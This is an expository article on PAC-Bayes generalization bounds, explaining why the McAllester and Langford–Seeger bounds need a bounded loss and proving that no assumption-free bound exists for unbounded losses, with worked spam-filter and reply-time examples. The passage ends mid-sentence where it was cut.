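# PAC-Bayes bounds and unbounded losses: why the classical bounds need a bounded loss and what replaces it

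## What a PAC-Bayes bound says and when it can be computed

A PAC-Bayes bound is a guarantee from statistical learning theory, which studies when a rule learned from examples will also work on new ones. It applies to predictors drawn at random from a probability distribution called the posterior. The bound limits their average error on new data, using their average error on the training data and the distance between the posterior and a second distribution, the prior, which the learner must fix before looking at the data. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term that goes back to Leslie Valiant's 1984 work and means that the guarantee holds with high probability and up to a margin. "Bayes" refers to the names prior and posterior, but the mathematics doesn't require Bayes' rule or a prior that is in any sense true.

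PAC-Bayes bounds date from the late 1990s. Anyone with the training sample can compute the two best-known ones, McAllester's bound and the Langford–Seeger bound, but both require the loss on a single prediction to have a known upper limit.

### A filter with random weights

An email filter might turn each message into a list x of 50 numbers, such as how often certain words occur. The filter has 50 weights. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results, and marks the message as spam if the total is positive. Each choice of weights is one predictor, h.

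The loss is the penalty for one prediction, here 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The risk L(h) is the average loss over the distribution that messages come from, so for this loss it is the error rate on new mail. The learner cannot calculate L(h) because the distribution is unknown, but it can calculate the empirical risk L̂(h), the average loss on n labelled messages drawn independently from that distribution.

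If we fix the weights before seeing any mail, L̂(h) is a fair estimate of L(h). With 10,000 messages, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard limit on how far an average of bounded independent quantities strays from its mean) puts L(h) below L̂(h) + 0.0123 for at least 95% of samples. This guarantee fails for trained weights, because the learner chose them to do well on these same 10,000 messages. If the learner chooses among only M candidates, we can add up their M failure probabilities, which replaces ln(1/δ) in the bound with ln(M/δ). This doesn't work for real-valued weights, because M is then infinite.

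PAC-Bayes bounds deal with this by replacing single predictors with distributions over them. The prior π is a distribution over predictors that the learner fixes before seeing the data. In the filter example, π gives each weight an independent Gaussian value with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The posterior ρ is any distribution the learner chooses after seeing the data, and it need not be the posterior given by Bayes' rule. Here ρ is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights m, with standard deviation 0.1 for each weight. The filter classifies each message using a fresh set of weights drawn from ρ, a procedure that Seeger (2002), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, calls a Gibbs classifier. L(ρ) and L̂(ρ) denote the averages of L(h) and L̂(h) over such draws.

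The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(ρ‖π) measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. It is the average, over h drawn from ρ, of the logarithm of the ratio between the density of ρ at h and the density of π at h. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and infinite when ρ gives positive probability to predictors that π rules out. For Gaussians there is a formula, which Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, uses for exactly this kind of prior. With d weights, prior standard deviation σ and posterior standard deviation s,

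KL(ρ‖π) = ‖m‖²/(2σ²) + (d/2)·(s²/σ² + ln(σ²/s²) − 1).

For the filter, d = 50, σ = 1 and s = 0.1. If the vector m has length 4.4, the divergence is 9.7 + 90.4, or about 100. The first term comes from moving the centre away from zero, and the much larger second term comes from narrowing the spread of the 50 weights to a tenth of its original size. A wider posterior would lower the divergence, but the filter would then make more mistakes on the training mail.

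### The two classical bounds

Let the loss lie in [0, 1] and choose a confidence parameter δ, the probability with which one is willing to see the bound fail. McAllester's bound, in its modern form, is as follows. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample, every posterior ρ satisfies

L(ρ) ≤ L̂(ρ) + √( (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

The Langford–Seeger bound replaces the plain difference between the two risks with a different measure of distance. For a and b between 0 and 1, the binary divergence is

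kl(a, b) = a·ln(a/b) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)),

which is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability a and one that lands heads with probability b. It is zero when a = b and grows as b moves away from a. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior ρ satisfies

kl(L̂(ρ), L(ρ)) ≤ (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

The upper limit on the risk is the largest b for which kl(L̂(ρ), b) does not exceed the right-hand side. Since kl(a, b) increases with b when b is above a, a one-dimensional search finds this value quickly. *PAC-Bayes-Chernoff bounds for unbounded losses* (Casado, Pérez and colleagues, 2024) compares the two bounds in this form and notes that the Langford–Seeger bound is tighter, while McAllester's is easier to read and to minimise.

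KL(ρ‖π) is usually the term on the right that matters. The confidence term ln(1/δ) grows only slowly as δ shrinks. The remaining term, ln(2√n), is harder to interpret. Maurer (2004) introduced this form of the bound in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* and described the larger term it replaced, ln(2n), as "difficult to understand". Maurer also proved that for 0-or-1 losses the quantity that 2√n bounds is at least √n, so removing the term would take a different kind of proof. Other bounds remove the term or reduce it to ln(ln n), but they multiply KL(ρ‖π) by a constant above 1. For the filter, with n = 10,000, the term is 5.3, so any constant above 1.053 would add more to the bound than removing the term could subtract.

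The bound holds for every posterior ρ at once. The probability of drawing a sample for which the inequality fails for even one ρ is at most δ, however the learner chooses ρ. The learner can therefore evaluate the bound for many posteriors and keep the best without increasing δ. *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (McAllester, 2003) shows that, for a finite set of predictors, the best posterior is a Gibbs distribution, which multiplies the prior probability of each predictor h by exp(−β·L̂(h)) for a suitable β and then rescales. But a learner who adjusts the prior π after seeing the sample loses the guarantee.

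Both bounds also concern the average of L(h) over ρ, but a user may prefer one fixed filter to a random one. Seeger notes that, for a posterior like the Gaussian above, the filter with the averaged weights errs at most twice as often as the random filter. Twice either bound is therefore a guarantee for the fixed filter, though usually a loose one.

### One case in numbers

Suppose n = 10,000, KL(ρ‖π) = 100 and δ = 0.05, and the random filter misclassifies 5% of its training messages. Then ln(2√n/δ) = ln 4,000 ≈ 8.3, and the numerator in both bounds is about 108.3.

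McAllester's bound adds √(108.3/20,000) = 0.074 to the empirical risk, which gives 0.124. For the Langford–Seeger bound, the right-hand side is 0.01083, and the largest b with kl(0.05, b) ≤ 0.01083 is 0.089. From the same data, we can conclude that the filter misclassifies at most 12.4% of new mail using McAllester's bound, or at most 8.9% using Langford–Seeger. Reducing δ a hundredfold, to 0.0005, would raise McAllester's bound only to 0.125.

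How much the binary divergence helps depends on the empirical risk. With everything else unchanged:

| Empirical risk L̂(ρ) | McAllester's bound | Langford–Seeger bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.074 | 0.011 |
| 0.05 | 0.124 | 0.089 |
| 0.20 | 0.274 | 0.263 |
| 0.50 | 0.574 | 0.573 |

A low error rate is easier to estimate accurately because a mistake with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and only 0.0475 at p = 0.05. The binary divergence in the Langford–Seeger bound takes this into account. McAllester's bound follows from that bound by Pinsker's inequality, kl(a, b) ≥ 2(a − b)², which in effect uses the variance at p = 0.5 for every error rate.

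Neither bound is useful when the divergence is too large for the sample size. In this example, McAllester's bound exceeds 1 once KL(ρ‖π) is above roughly 18,000. Such a bound is called "vacuous" because an error rate can never exceed 1. Alquier gives an example of a small neural network with 1,000,100 weights, each either −1 or +1. With a uniform prior and a posterior concentrated on a single network, the divergence is 1,000,100 × ln 2, about 693,000. With no errors on 10,000 training images, the bound is about 5.9 (Alquier prints 13.58, which does not match the formula, but either value is vacuous). Bounds below 1 for practical neural networks first appeared in 2017, in work by Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy.

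### Where the bounds came from

John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson published a PAC analysis of a Bayesian estimator in 1997. McAllester's *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* followed in 1998. Its simplest guarantee covers a finite or countably infinite set of predictors. The penalty for choosing h is ln(1/π(h)), which equals KL(ρ‖π) when ρ puts all its weight on h. Another theorem allows any set of predictors and any prior, but the posterior must be the prior restricted to some subset of the predictors and rescaled. McAllester extended that result to arbitrary posteriors in 1999 and gave it a cleaner proof in the 2003 paper, with help from Robert Schapire. That version has ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2 in place of ln(2√n/δ), and 2n − 1 in place of 2n. For the filter, it gives 0.126 rather than 0.124.

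Langford and Seeger introduced the binary divergence into PAC-Bayes bounds in a 2001 technical report. Langford, Seeger and Megiddo's conference paper of the same year, *An Improved Predictive Accuracy Bound for Averaging Classifiers*, still used McAllester's square-root version. Seeger's 2002 report gives the binary-divergence bound with ln((n + 1)/δ) and a much shorter proof, and Maurer reduced the logarithmic term to ln(2√n/δ) in 2004. Maurer's proof covers n ≥ 8, and Germain and colleagues checked smaller samples numerically in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015).

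The formula now called McAllester's bound differs slightly from the one McAllester proved. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) explains that the current formula is the Langford–Seeger bound with Maurer's constant, weakened by Pinsker's inequality. For the filter, replacing Seeger's constant with Maurer's lowers the limit only from 0.0895 to 0.0887, though the constants matter when samples are small.

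### Empirical bounds and oracle bounds

A bound is empirical if we can compute its right-hand side from the sample, the prior, the posterior and δ. Both classical bounds are empirical. For the filter, even the average over random weights has a closed form. On a message x with label y (+1 for spam, −1 otherwise), the weighted total is Gaussian with mean m·x and standard deviation s‖x‖, so the chance of a mistake is Φ(−y(m·x)/(s‖x‖)), where Φ is the Gaussian distribution function. Averaging this over the 10,000 messages gives L̂(ρ). McAllester pointed out that a learning algorithm can therefore output a performance guarantee with its predictor, even if its search for a good one was incomplete.

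Casado and colleagues call a bound an oracle bound if its right-hand side contains a quantity that depends on the unknown data distribution, such as the variance of the loss on future messages. Such a bound can be true and still yield no number until somebody supplies that quantity or an assumption that limits it.

Other authors, including Alquier, use "oracle bound" in a narrower sense. In Alquier's tutorial, an oracle bound compares the risk of the learned predictor with the smallest risk that any predictor in the set achieves, plus a remainder that shrinks as n grows. It shows how much could still be gained from more data, which an empirical bound cannot show. The smallest achievable risk is unknown, so every bound of this kind is also an oracle bound in the sense used here. The converse is false, because a bound can contain an unknown variance without comparing the predictor with any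 other.

What makes the classical bounds empirical is the assumption that the loss lies in [0, 1], or more generally in a known interval [0, B] for every predictor and every possible example. In the general case one divides the loss by B, applies the bound and multiplies back, so that McAllester's bound becomes

L(ρ) ≤ L̂(ρ) + B·√( (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

The spam filter's loss is either 0 or 1, so B = 1. Suppose instead that the same 50 weights predict how many minutes will pass before the recipient replies, and that the loss is the squared difference between prediction and outcome. A prediction that is off by 10 minutes gives a loss of 100, and one that is off by a day gives a loss of about two million. Because the loss has no maximum, no value of B works. The binary divergence is also undefined once the empirical risk exceeds 1, and one step of the proof requires a bounded loss.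 Seeger wrote in 2002 that, as far as he knew, it was an open problem whether the PAC-Bayesian technique extends to unbounded losses.

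## How the proof works and where the ceiling on the loss enters

Most of the proof of a PAC-Bayes bound works for any loss. The ceiling B matters only near the end, when we need to bound an average that depends on the unknown data distribution. It is easiest to first prove a general bound that contains this average, then use B to bound the average.

### Moving from the prior to the posterior

We choose a number λ > 0 and a prior π before seeing the sample. For each predictor h, let φ(h) = λ(L(h) − L̂(h)), which is large when h does much better on the training sample than on new data. We want to bound E_ρ[φ(h)], the average of φ over predictors drawn from the posterior ρ. This is difficult because ρ depends on the sample.

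A change of measure, named after Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan, replaces the average over ρ with an average over π, which cannot have adapted to the sample:

E_ρ[φ(h)] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln E_π[exp(φ(h))].

Suppose the prior gives equal probability to 1,000 filters and the learner puts all its weight on one of them, h*. Then KL(ρ‖π) = ln 1,000, and the inequality becomes exp(φ(h*)) ≤ 1,000 × (the average of exp(φ) over all the filters). This is true because the average of 1,000 positive numbers is at least a thousandth of any one of them.

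The general proof, in Alquier's tutorial, is almost as short. Let π_φ be the distribution that multiplies the prior density at each h by exp(φ(h)) and then rescales. Writing out the definition of the KL divergence gives

KL(ρ‖π_φ) = KL(ρ‖π) − E_ρ[φ(h)] + ln E_π[exp(φ(h))],

and the left-hand side is never negative. It is zero when ρ = π_φ, the posterior that leans towards the predictors whose training error flatters them most. For that posterior the Donsker–Varadhan inequality is an equality.

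The tutorial states the result for bounded φ only for convenience, and this step does not require a bounded loss. If φ is unbounded, we can cut it off at ±M, apply the inequality, and let M grow. If the prior average of exp(φ) is infinite, the inequality still holds but is useless.

### Moving from one sample to nearly all samples

The quantity E_π[exp(φ(h))] still depends on the sample, through L̂(h). Call it Z. Markov's inequality limits the probability that a non-negative random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean to at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, ln Z is at most ln E_S[Z] + ln(1/δ), where E_S is the average over samples of size n. Combining this with the change of measure and dividing by λ gives the general theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior ρ satisfies

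L(ρ) ≤ L̂(ρ) + (1/λ)·[KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + Ψ(λ, n)],

where

Ψ(λ, n) = ln E_π E_S[exp(λ(L(h) − L̂(h)))].

Alquier, Ridgway and Chopin proved the theorem with an upper bound f(λ, n) in place of Ψ, as a variant of an earlier result by Olivier Catoni, in *On the properties of variational approximations of Gibbs posteriors* (2015). Germain, Bach and colleagues stated it with Ψ and gave the proof followed here in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (2016).

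Z does not depend on ρ, so applying Markov's inequality once covers every posterior. The KL divergence comes from the change of measure, and ln(1/δ) from Markov's inequality. If we only want a guarantee on average over samples, we can skip Markov's inequality, and the ln(1/δ) term disappears.

The proof so far has not used a ceiling on the loss. In *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020), Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues give a version of the theorem that holds for any loss, for dependent examples, and for a prior that depends on the sample. They argue that the usual assumptions only help to limit the exponential moment, the average inside Ψ. For example, we need the prior not to depend on the sample so that we can swap the two averages and take the one over samples first, with h held fixed. L̂(h) is then an average of n independent losses, for which standard inequalities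 exist.

The theorem is an oracle bound, because Ψ depends on the unknown data distribution. For a single predictor and small λ/n, Ψ is roughly λ²/(2n) times the variance of the loss on future examples, which cannot be known with certainty from the training sample. The fact that losses are never negative gives a bound on Ψ, but one too weak to be useful. It implies L(h) − L̂(h) ≤ L(h), and so Ψ ≤ λL(h) for a single predictor. Substituting this into the theorem gives L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + L(h) + ln(1/δ)/λ, which is true of any predictor, whatever the data.

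### Hoeffding's lemma

If the loss lies in [0, B], we can limit Ψ by a number that is the same for every data distribution. Hoeffding's lemma concerns a random quantity V with mean zero that stays within an interval of length B. For every t,

ln E[exp(tV)] ≤ t²B²/8.

To see why, let K(t) be the left-hand side. K and its slope are both zero at t = 0. The second derivative of K at t is the variance V would have if we reweighted its distribution in proportion to exp(tV). The reweighted variable still lies in an interval of length B, so its variance is at most B²/4, the variance of a variable that takes each endpoint with probability 1/2. Integrating this bound twice from 0 gives K(t) ≤ t²B²/8.

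In our case V is L(h) minus the loss of h on one example, and t = λ/n. The n examples are independent, so their contributions add up to at most n·(λ/n)²·B²/8. This limit holds for each h separately, and so it survives the average over the prior:

Ψ(λ, n) ≤ λ²B²/(8n).

The lemma uses only the length of the interval, but the same B has to work for every predictor that the prior can produce. The inequality holds even if we don't know B, but then we cannot compute its right-hand side.

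Germain and colleagues have λ²B²/(2n), which is four times larger. They observe that V lies between −B and B and apply the lemma to that interval, although L(h) is a constant once h is fixed, so V only ranges over an interval of length B. Alquier and colleagues also have the larger constant in their treatment of classification, where B = 1. With the smaller one, the general theorem becomes

L(ρ) ≤ L̂(ρ) + λB²/(8n) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/λ.

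Every term on the right-hand side can now be computed. Alquier and colleagues also note that a prior with light enough tails can sometimes replace the ceiling on the loss. This is one of several conditions that can be used in place of Hoeffding's lemma.

### Choosing λ

As λ grows, the term λB²/(8n) rises and the term containing the KL divergence falls. If λ grows in proportion to n, the first term never shrinks, however much data we collect. If λ stays constant, the second never shrinks. They shrink at the same rate when λ is of order √n, and both are then of order 1/√n. The λ that makes their sum smallest is

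λ = √(8n·(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)))/B,

and the sum is then B·√((KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)). For the spam filter (B = 1, n = 10,000, KL(ρ‖π) = 100, δ = 0.05), this λ is about 2,870, and the bound adds 0.072 to the empirical risk.

The table shows how much the bound adds to the empirical risk for different choices of λ, with the divergence fixed at 100 as the sample grows.

| n | λ = √n | λ = n | Best λ |
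|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.03 | 0.135 | 0.072 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.103 | 0.125 | 0.0072 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0103 | 0.125 | 0.0007 |

With λ = n, the amount the bound adds to the empirical loss never falls below B²/8, which is 0.125 for B = 1. With λ = √n, that amount goes to zero, but slowly, because this choice of λ does not depend on the size of the divergence. At n = 10,000, the bound with λ = √n is vacuous, and λ = n gives a tighter one.

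People do use λ = n, because when the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the outcome, the posterior that minimises the bound is the one given by Bayes' rule. Germain and colleagues computed several bounds for a simulated regression problem with 20 inputs, after cropping this loss to the interval [1, 4]. With λ = n, the bound fell only from 6.4 at n = 10 to 5.8 at n = 1,000,000. The cropped loss never exceeds 4, so the bound was vacuous throughout. Their larger constant contributes 4.5 of the 5.8, and the constant from the narrower interval would have contributed 1.1. With λ = √n, the bound converged to the risk but gave good guarantees only above roughly 100,000 examples.

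The best λ depends on KL(ρ‖π), which the learner knows only after seeing the sample, but the theorem requires λ to be chosen beforehand. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues report that the proofs of two published extensions of McAllester's bound optimise λ afterwards without correcting for the choice (one pair of authors later corrected their result). One valid method is to fix a finite list of values in advance and add the logarithm of the list's length to ln(1/δ), as with a finite set of candidate predictors. Alquier recommends powers of e between 1 and n. For n = 10,000 there are ten of them, so the added term is ln 10 ≈ 2.3. The nearest to the best value is e⁸ ≈ 2,981, and the bound then adds 0.0726 to the filter's empirical risk, slightly less than the 0.0736 that McAllester's bound adds.

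### What Hoeffding's lemma gives away

Hoeffding's lemma allows for the largest variance possible on the interval. At λ = 2,870 it gives Ψ ≤ 103, whereas the exact value for a single filter with a 5% error rate is 18.

We cannot use 18 in the bound for the trained filter, because Ψ averages over predictors drawn from the prior. Filters with random weights are wrong about half the time, and at an error rate of 50% the exact value is 102.6. So with the plain difference L − L̂, the noise of the bad predictors in the prior loosens the bound even when the posterior is accurate. To avoid this, we need to compare the two risks with a function whose exponential moment is about the same for accurate and inaccurate predictors.

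### The same proof with the binary divergence

The Langford–Seeger bound uses the binary divergence for this comparison. Put φ(h) = n·kl(L̂(h), L(h)) in place of the plain difference. The change of measure and Markov's inequality work as before and give

E_ρ[n·kl(L̂(h), L(h))] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + ln E_π E_S[exp(n·kl(L̂(h), L(h)))].

The left-hand side is an average of divergences, but we want the divergence between the averages L̂(ρ) and L(ρ). Since kl is a convex function of its two arguments, Jensen's inequality (a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function) shows that the divergence between the averages is at most the average divergence. Rivasplata and colleagues give the same argument for any convex comparison function.

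It remains to limit the exponential moment. Take first a loss that is 0 or 1, and a predictor with error rate p. The number of mistakes k on n examples follows a binomial distribution, so k mistakes have probability C(n, k)·pᵏ·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) counts the ways to choose which k examples are the mistakes. When there are k mistakes, the definition of kl gives

exp(n·kl(k/n, p)) = (k/n)ᵏ·(1 − k/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ / (pᵏ·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ).

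This is the ratio between the probability of the observed mistakes under the best-fitting error rate k/n and their probability under the true rate p. Multiplying it by the binomial probability cancels every p, and the sum over k is

ξ(n) = Σₖ C(n, k)·(k/n)ᵏ·(1 − k/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

For n = 2, the three terms are 1, 0.5 and 1, so ξ(2) = 2.5 whether a filter errs 1% or 40% of the time. *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) works through the same cancellation line by line, following *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote*.

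The cancellation removes the data distribution from the bound, along with the penalty for bad predictors in the prior, and leaves a known function of n. Maurer used Stirling's formula for factorials to show that ξ(n) is at most exp(1/(12n))·√(πn/2) + 2, and simplified this to 2√n. For n = 10,000, the longer expression gives 127 and the simpler one gives 200. Using the longer expression lowers the numerator of the filter's bound only from 108.3 to 107.8.

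Losses between 0 and 1 need one more argument, also due to Maurer. It replaces the loss on each example with an independent coin flip that gives 1 with probability equal to the loss and 0 otherwise, so a loss of 0.3 becomes a flip that gives 1 with probability 0.3. Each flip's expected value is the original loss. Since exp(n·kl(·, L(h))) is a convex function of the losses, Jensen's inequality shows that the flips can only raise its expected value. So a loss in [0, 1] has an exponential moment no larger than that of a 0-or-1 loss with the same mean, and the bound 2√n holds for both. The argument uses each loss as a probability, so it fails for losses above 1.

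According to Maurer, Markov's inequality is the loosest step in this proof. He tested the other steps with a posterior that weights each predictor in proportion to exp(n·kl(L̂(h), L(h))). With this posterior and 0-or-1 losses, the expected value that the proof bounds above by 2√n is at least √n.

Catoni found a comparison function that does without ξ(n):

φ(h) = −n·ln(1 − L(h)·(1 − exp(−λ/n))) − λL̂(h).

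For 0-or-1 losses, the expected value of exp(−λL̂(h)) is (1 − p(1 − exp(−λ/n)))ⁿ. The first term in φ cancels it, so the exponential moment is 1 and its logarithm is 0. We have to fix λ in advance, however. For the filter, λ = 6,000 gives a risk bound of 0.0875, compared with 0.0887 from the Langford–Seeger bound.

### Recovering McAllester's bound

Pinsker's inequality replaces kl(L̂(ρ), L(ρ)) in the Langford–Seeger bound with the smaller quantity 2(L(ρ) − L̂(ρ))², and solving for L(ρ) gives McAllester's bound. McAllester's own proof applied the change of measure directly to (2n − 1)(L(h) − L̂(h))², which is why the 2003 version contains 2n − 1.

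A sharper form of Pinsker's inequality, (a − b)²/(2b) ≤ kl(a, b) for a < b, keeps more of the advantage at low error rates. Write c for (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n). Solving for the risk gives a bound that Rivasplata and colleagues quote from earlier work by some of the same authors:

L(ρ) ≤ (√(L̂(ρ) + c) + √c)².

For the filter, c is 0.0054 and the bound on the risk is 0.095, much closer to the Langford–Seeger value than to McAllester's. The formula also requires no search for the largest b.

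### Two jobs for one assumption

In these proofs, the assumption that the loss lies in [0, 1] makes the comparison function meaningful and the exponential moment independent of the data distribution. The first is easy to get without a bounded loss, because some comparison functions work for any loss.

| Comparison function | Meaningful for risks above 1? | Limit on the exponential moment for losses in [0, 1] |
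|---|---|---|
| λ(L − L̂) | Yes | exp(λ²/(8n)) |
| 2n(L − L̂)² | Yes | 2√n |
| n·kl(L̂, L) | No | 2√n |
| Catoni's function | Only while L·(1 − exp(−λ/n)) is below 1 | 1 |

Without a ceiling on the loss, the limits in the last column no longer hold in general, even where the comparison function still makes sense. Suppose that this function is the squared difference and that the loss of h on one example has a Gaussian distribution with variance v. (Such a loss can be negative, as the negative logarithm of a probability density can.) Then L̂(h) is Gaussian with variance v/n, and the expected value of exp(2n(L(h) − L̂(h))²) is 1/√(1 − 4v) when v is below 1/4. When v is 1/4 or more, it is infinite for every sample size. A loss in [0, 1] can't have a variance above 1/4. A Gaussian loss can, and we would need to know something about the data distribution to be sure that v is below 1/4.

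With the plain difference, the same Gaussian loss gives Ψ = λ²v/(2n), which is finite for every v. This is one reason most work on unbounded losses starts from the general theorem with λ(L − L̂). The bound still contains v, so it is an oracle bound unless we know v or an upper limit on it.

### The price of a high ceiling

Rescaling a loss from [0, 1] to [0, B] multiplies everything the bound adds by B. Consider again the 50 weights that predict how many minutes will pass before a reply. Suppose that the mail system answers automatically after 10 minutes, and that we cut off predictions below 0 or above 10. The squared error then lies in [0, 100], so B = 100. Keep n = 10,000, KL(ρ‖π) = 100 and δ = 0.05. The limits on the average squared error for new mail, in square minutes, are:

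| Average squared error on the sample | McAllester's bound | Langford–Seeger bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 7.5 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 12.4 | 8.9 |

McAllester's bound adds 7.4 however small the observed errors are. Bringing this back to the spam filter's 0.074 would take about 10,000 times as many messages, or 100 million, because the added amount shrinks only as 1/√n. The ceiling affects the Langford–Seeger bound less when the observed errors are small. If the empirical risk is zero, the added amount shrinks as 1/n, so 100 times as many messages would offset the ceiling.

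The Langford–Seeger bound is still pessimistic about a predictor that is usually off by about a minute. If the errors were Gaussian with a standard deviation of one minute, the squared error would have mean 1 and variance 2 (the cut-off at 10 minutes hardly changes this). Hoeffding's lemma allows for a variance of 100²/4 = 2,500. Maurer's coins replace a loss with mean 1 by a 1-in-100 chance of a loss of 100, which has variance 99, as if the predictor were exactly right 99 times out of 100 and off by ten minutes the other time.

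If the automatic answer comes after a day instead, B is about 2.07 million. If the predictor was exactly right on all 10,000 training messages, McAllester's bound guarantees only that its root-mean-square error on new mail is below 6.5 hours, and the Langford–Seeger bound guarantees that it is below 2.5 hours. These limits are about 27% and 10% of the deadline, and the percentages are the same for any other deadline. If there is no deadline, both limits are infinite.

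## Why no bound can do without an assumption when the loss has no ceiling

The infinite limits in the last example come from two particular proofs, but no other proof can give a finite bound for a loss with no maximum without an assumption about the data distribution. For such a loss, any bound that we can compute from the sample alone and that holds for every data distribution is infinite on nearly every sample. We can show this with one predictor and a little arithmetic.

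### Two distributions, one sample

Suppose we test a fixed predictor h on n = 1,000 messages. Under the zero distribution, its loss is always 0, so its risk is 0. Under the rare-loss distribution, its loss is M with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its risk is pM.

A sample from the rare-loss distribution is all zeros with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose p is small enough that this probability exceeds δ, and let U be the bound's value on an all-zero sample. If U were below pM, the bound would fail on every such sample, and so with probability above δ. A valid bound therefore has U ≥ pM.

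With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, a sample of all zeros has probability above δ for any p below 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) = 0.00299. Just under that value, M = 1,000 gives a risk of about 3, and M = 1,000,000 gives a risk of about 3,000. In the reply-time problem, these values of M correspond to errors of 32 minutes and nearly 17 hours on about one message in 334. The sample of zeros is the same whatever M is, so U must be at least pM for every M and is therefore infinite. A predictor that never makes a mistake has zero loss on every sample, so it always gets an infinite bound.

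*Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) proves that, without assumptions, no procedure can give intervals of limited length for a mean, even if it uses random numbers. Suppose the loss is M with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its mean is pM. If we hold pM at a value m and let p shrink, the chance of a sample of zeros approaches 1, so the bound computed from such a sample may fall below m with probability at most δ over the random numbers. This is true for every m, so that bound is finite with probability at most δ. A procedure that ignores the data and outputs 0 with probability δ and infinity otherwise does equally well.

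The argument applies to a held-out test set, because h was fixed before we saw the messages. In PAC-Bayes terms, the prior and posterior both put all their weight on h, so KL(ρ‖π) = 0. Testing on fresh data removes the penalty for searching among many predictors, but it doesn't remove the difficulty with rare losses.

Training doesn't remove the need for an assumption. Suppose a learner fits the 50 reply-time weights and computes a finite bound for the resulting posterior. Now change the data distribution so that, with a tiny probability p, the reply to an ordinary message takes T minutes. Samples without a late reply still give the same posterior and bound. But the posterior's risk grows without limit as T grows, whichever weights it concentrates on, so for large enough T the bound is wrong on all of these samples.

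The general theorem of the previous section still holds here, but rare losses can bring its exponential-moment term Ψ arbitrarily close to the upper limit λL(h), where the bound gives no information about the risk. With n = λ = 1,000, p = 0.0001 and M = 10,000, the risk is 1 and Ψ is 999.9, against a limit of 1,000.

### What a known ceiling changes

Now suppose that the loss cannot exceed B, and that we know B. The same argument works with M = B but no further, so on a sample of zeros a valid bound must be at least

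B·(1 − δ^(1/n)) ≈ B·ln(1/δ)/n.

This is finite, and it shrinks as n grows, but it is proportional to B. No proof can remove the ceiling from the bound.

For a single predictor with no errors on 1,000 examples, Catoni's bound, in the form Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues state, becomes B·(1 − δ^(1/n))/(1 − exp(−λ/n)), which approaches this minimum as λ grows.

| Bound (n = 1,000, δ = 0.05, KL = 0, no errors) | Value, as a fraction of B |
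|---|---|
| Smallest possible for any valid bound | 0.0030 |
| Catoni's, with λ = 6,000 | 0.0030 |
| Langford–Seeger | 0.0071 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 0.039 |
| McAllester's | 0.060 |

When the predictor makes no errors, the best classical bounds are already close to the minimum. Any large improvement would require a lower ceiling on the loss or other knowledge about it.

A similar limit applies to any predictor, not only one whose sample losses are all zero. Let P be a distribution of losses with mean μ, and replace each loss independently by B with probability p = 1 − (2δ)^(1/n). The new risk is μ + p(B − μ). With probability 2δ the sample contains no replaced loss, and it then has the same distribution as a sample from P. If the bound fell below the new risk on more than half of the samples from P, it would fail with probability above δ under the new distribution. A valid bound therefore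 exceeds the true risk μ by at least p(B − μ), or roughly B·ln(1/(2δ))/n, on at least half of the samples from P.

The reply-time predictor is usually off by about a minute. With n = 10,000 and a deadline of one day, B is about 2.07 million, so the excess is at least 477 square minutes. On half of all samples, no valid bound can guarantee a root-mean-square error below 22 minutes, although the true value is about one minute.

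If the loss has no ceiling, the same step shows that a valid bound is infinite with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever distribution the data come from. We can make p arbitrarily small and the replacement loss arbitrarily large, so that nearly every sample looks like one from P while the risk exceeds any finite value we choose.

### The theorem of Bahadur and Savage

Statisticians have known about this problem since the 1950s. Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved a more general result about learning a mean from a sample. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, sets out their argument. It concerns any class of distributions that meets three conditions:

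1. Every distribution in the class has a finite mean.
2. Every real number is the mean of some distribution in the class.
3. Mixing two distributions from the class, in any proportions, gives another distribution in the class.

The theorem applies to any statistic φ with values between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a test rejects a hypothesis given the sample. For each such φ, the largest expected value over all distributions with mean m is the same for every m, and so is the smallest. We therefore cannot reliably tell from the sample whether the mean is 0 or 5, even if we know it is one of the two.

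The proof mixes distributions as above. To get from a mean of 0 to a mean of 5, we take a distribution with mean 0 and replace each observation, with probability 0.0001, with a draw from a distribution with mean 50,000. With n = 1,000, about 90% of samples contain no replacement, so the expected value of φ under the mixture is at least 0.9 times its original value. A smaller probability and a correspondingly larger mean bring this factor as close to 1 as we like. The same step also works from a mean of 5 to a mean of 0.

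The theorem has several consequences:

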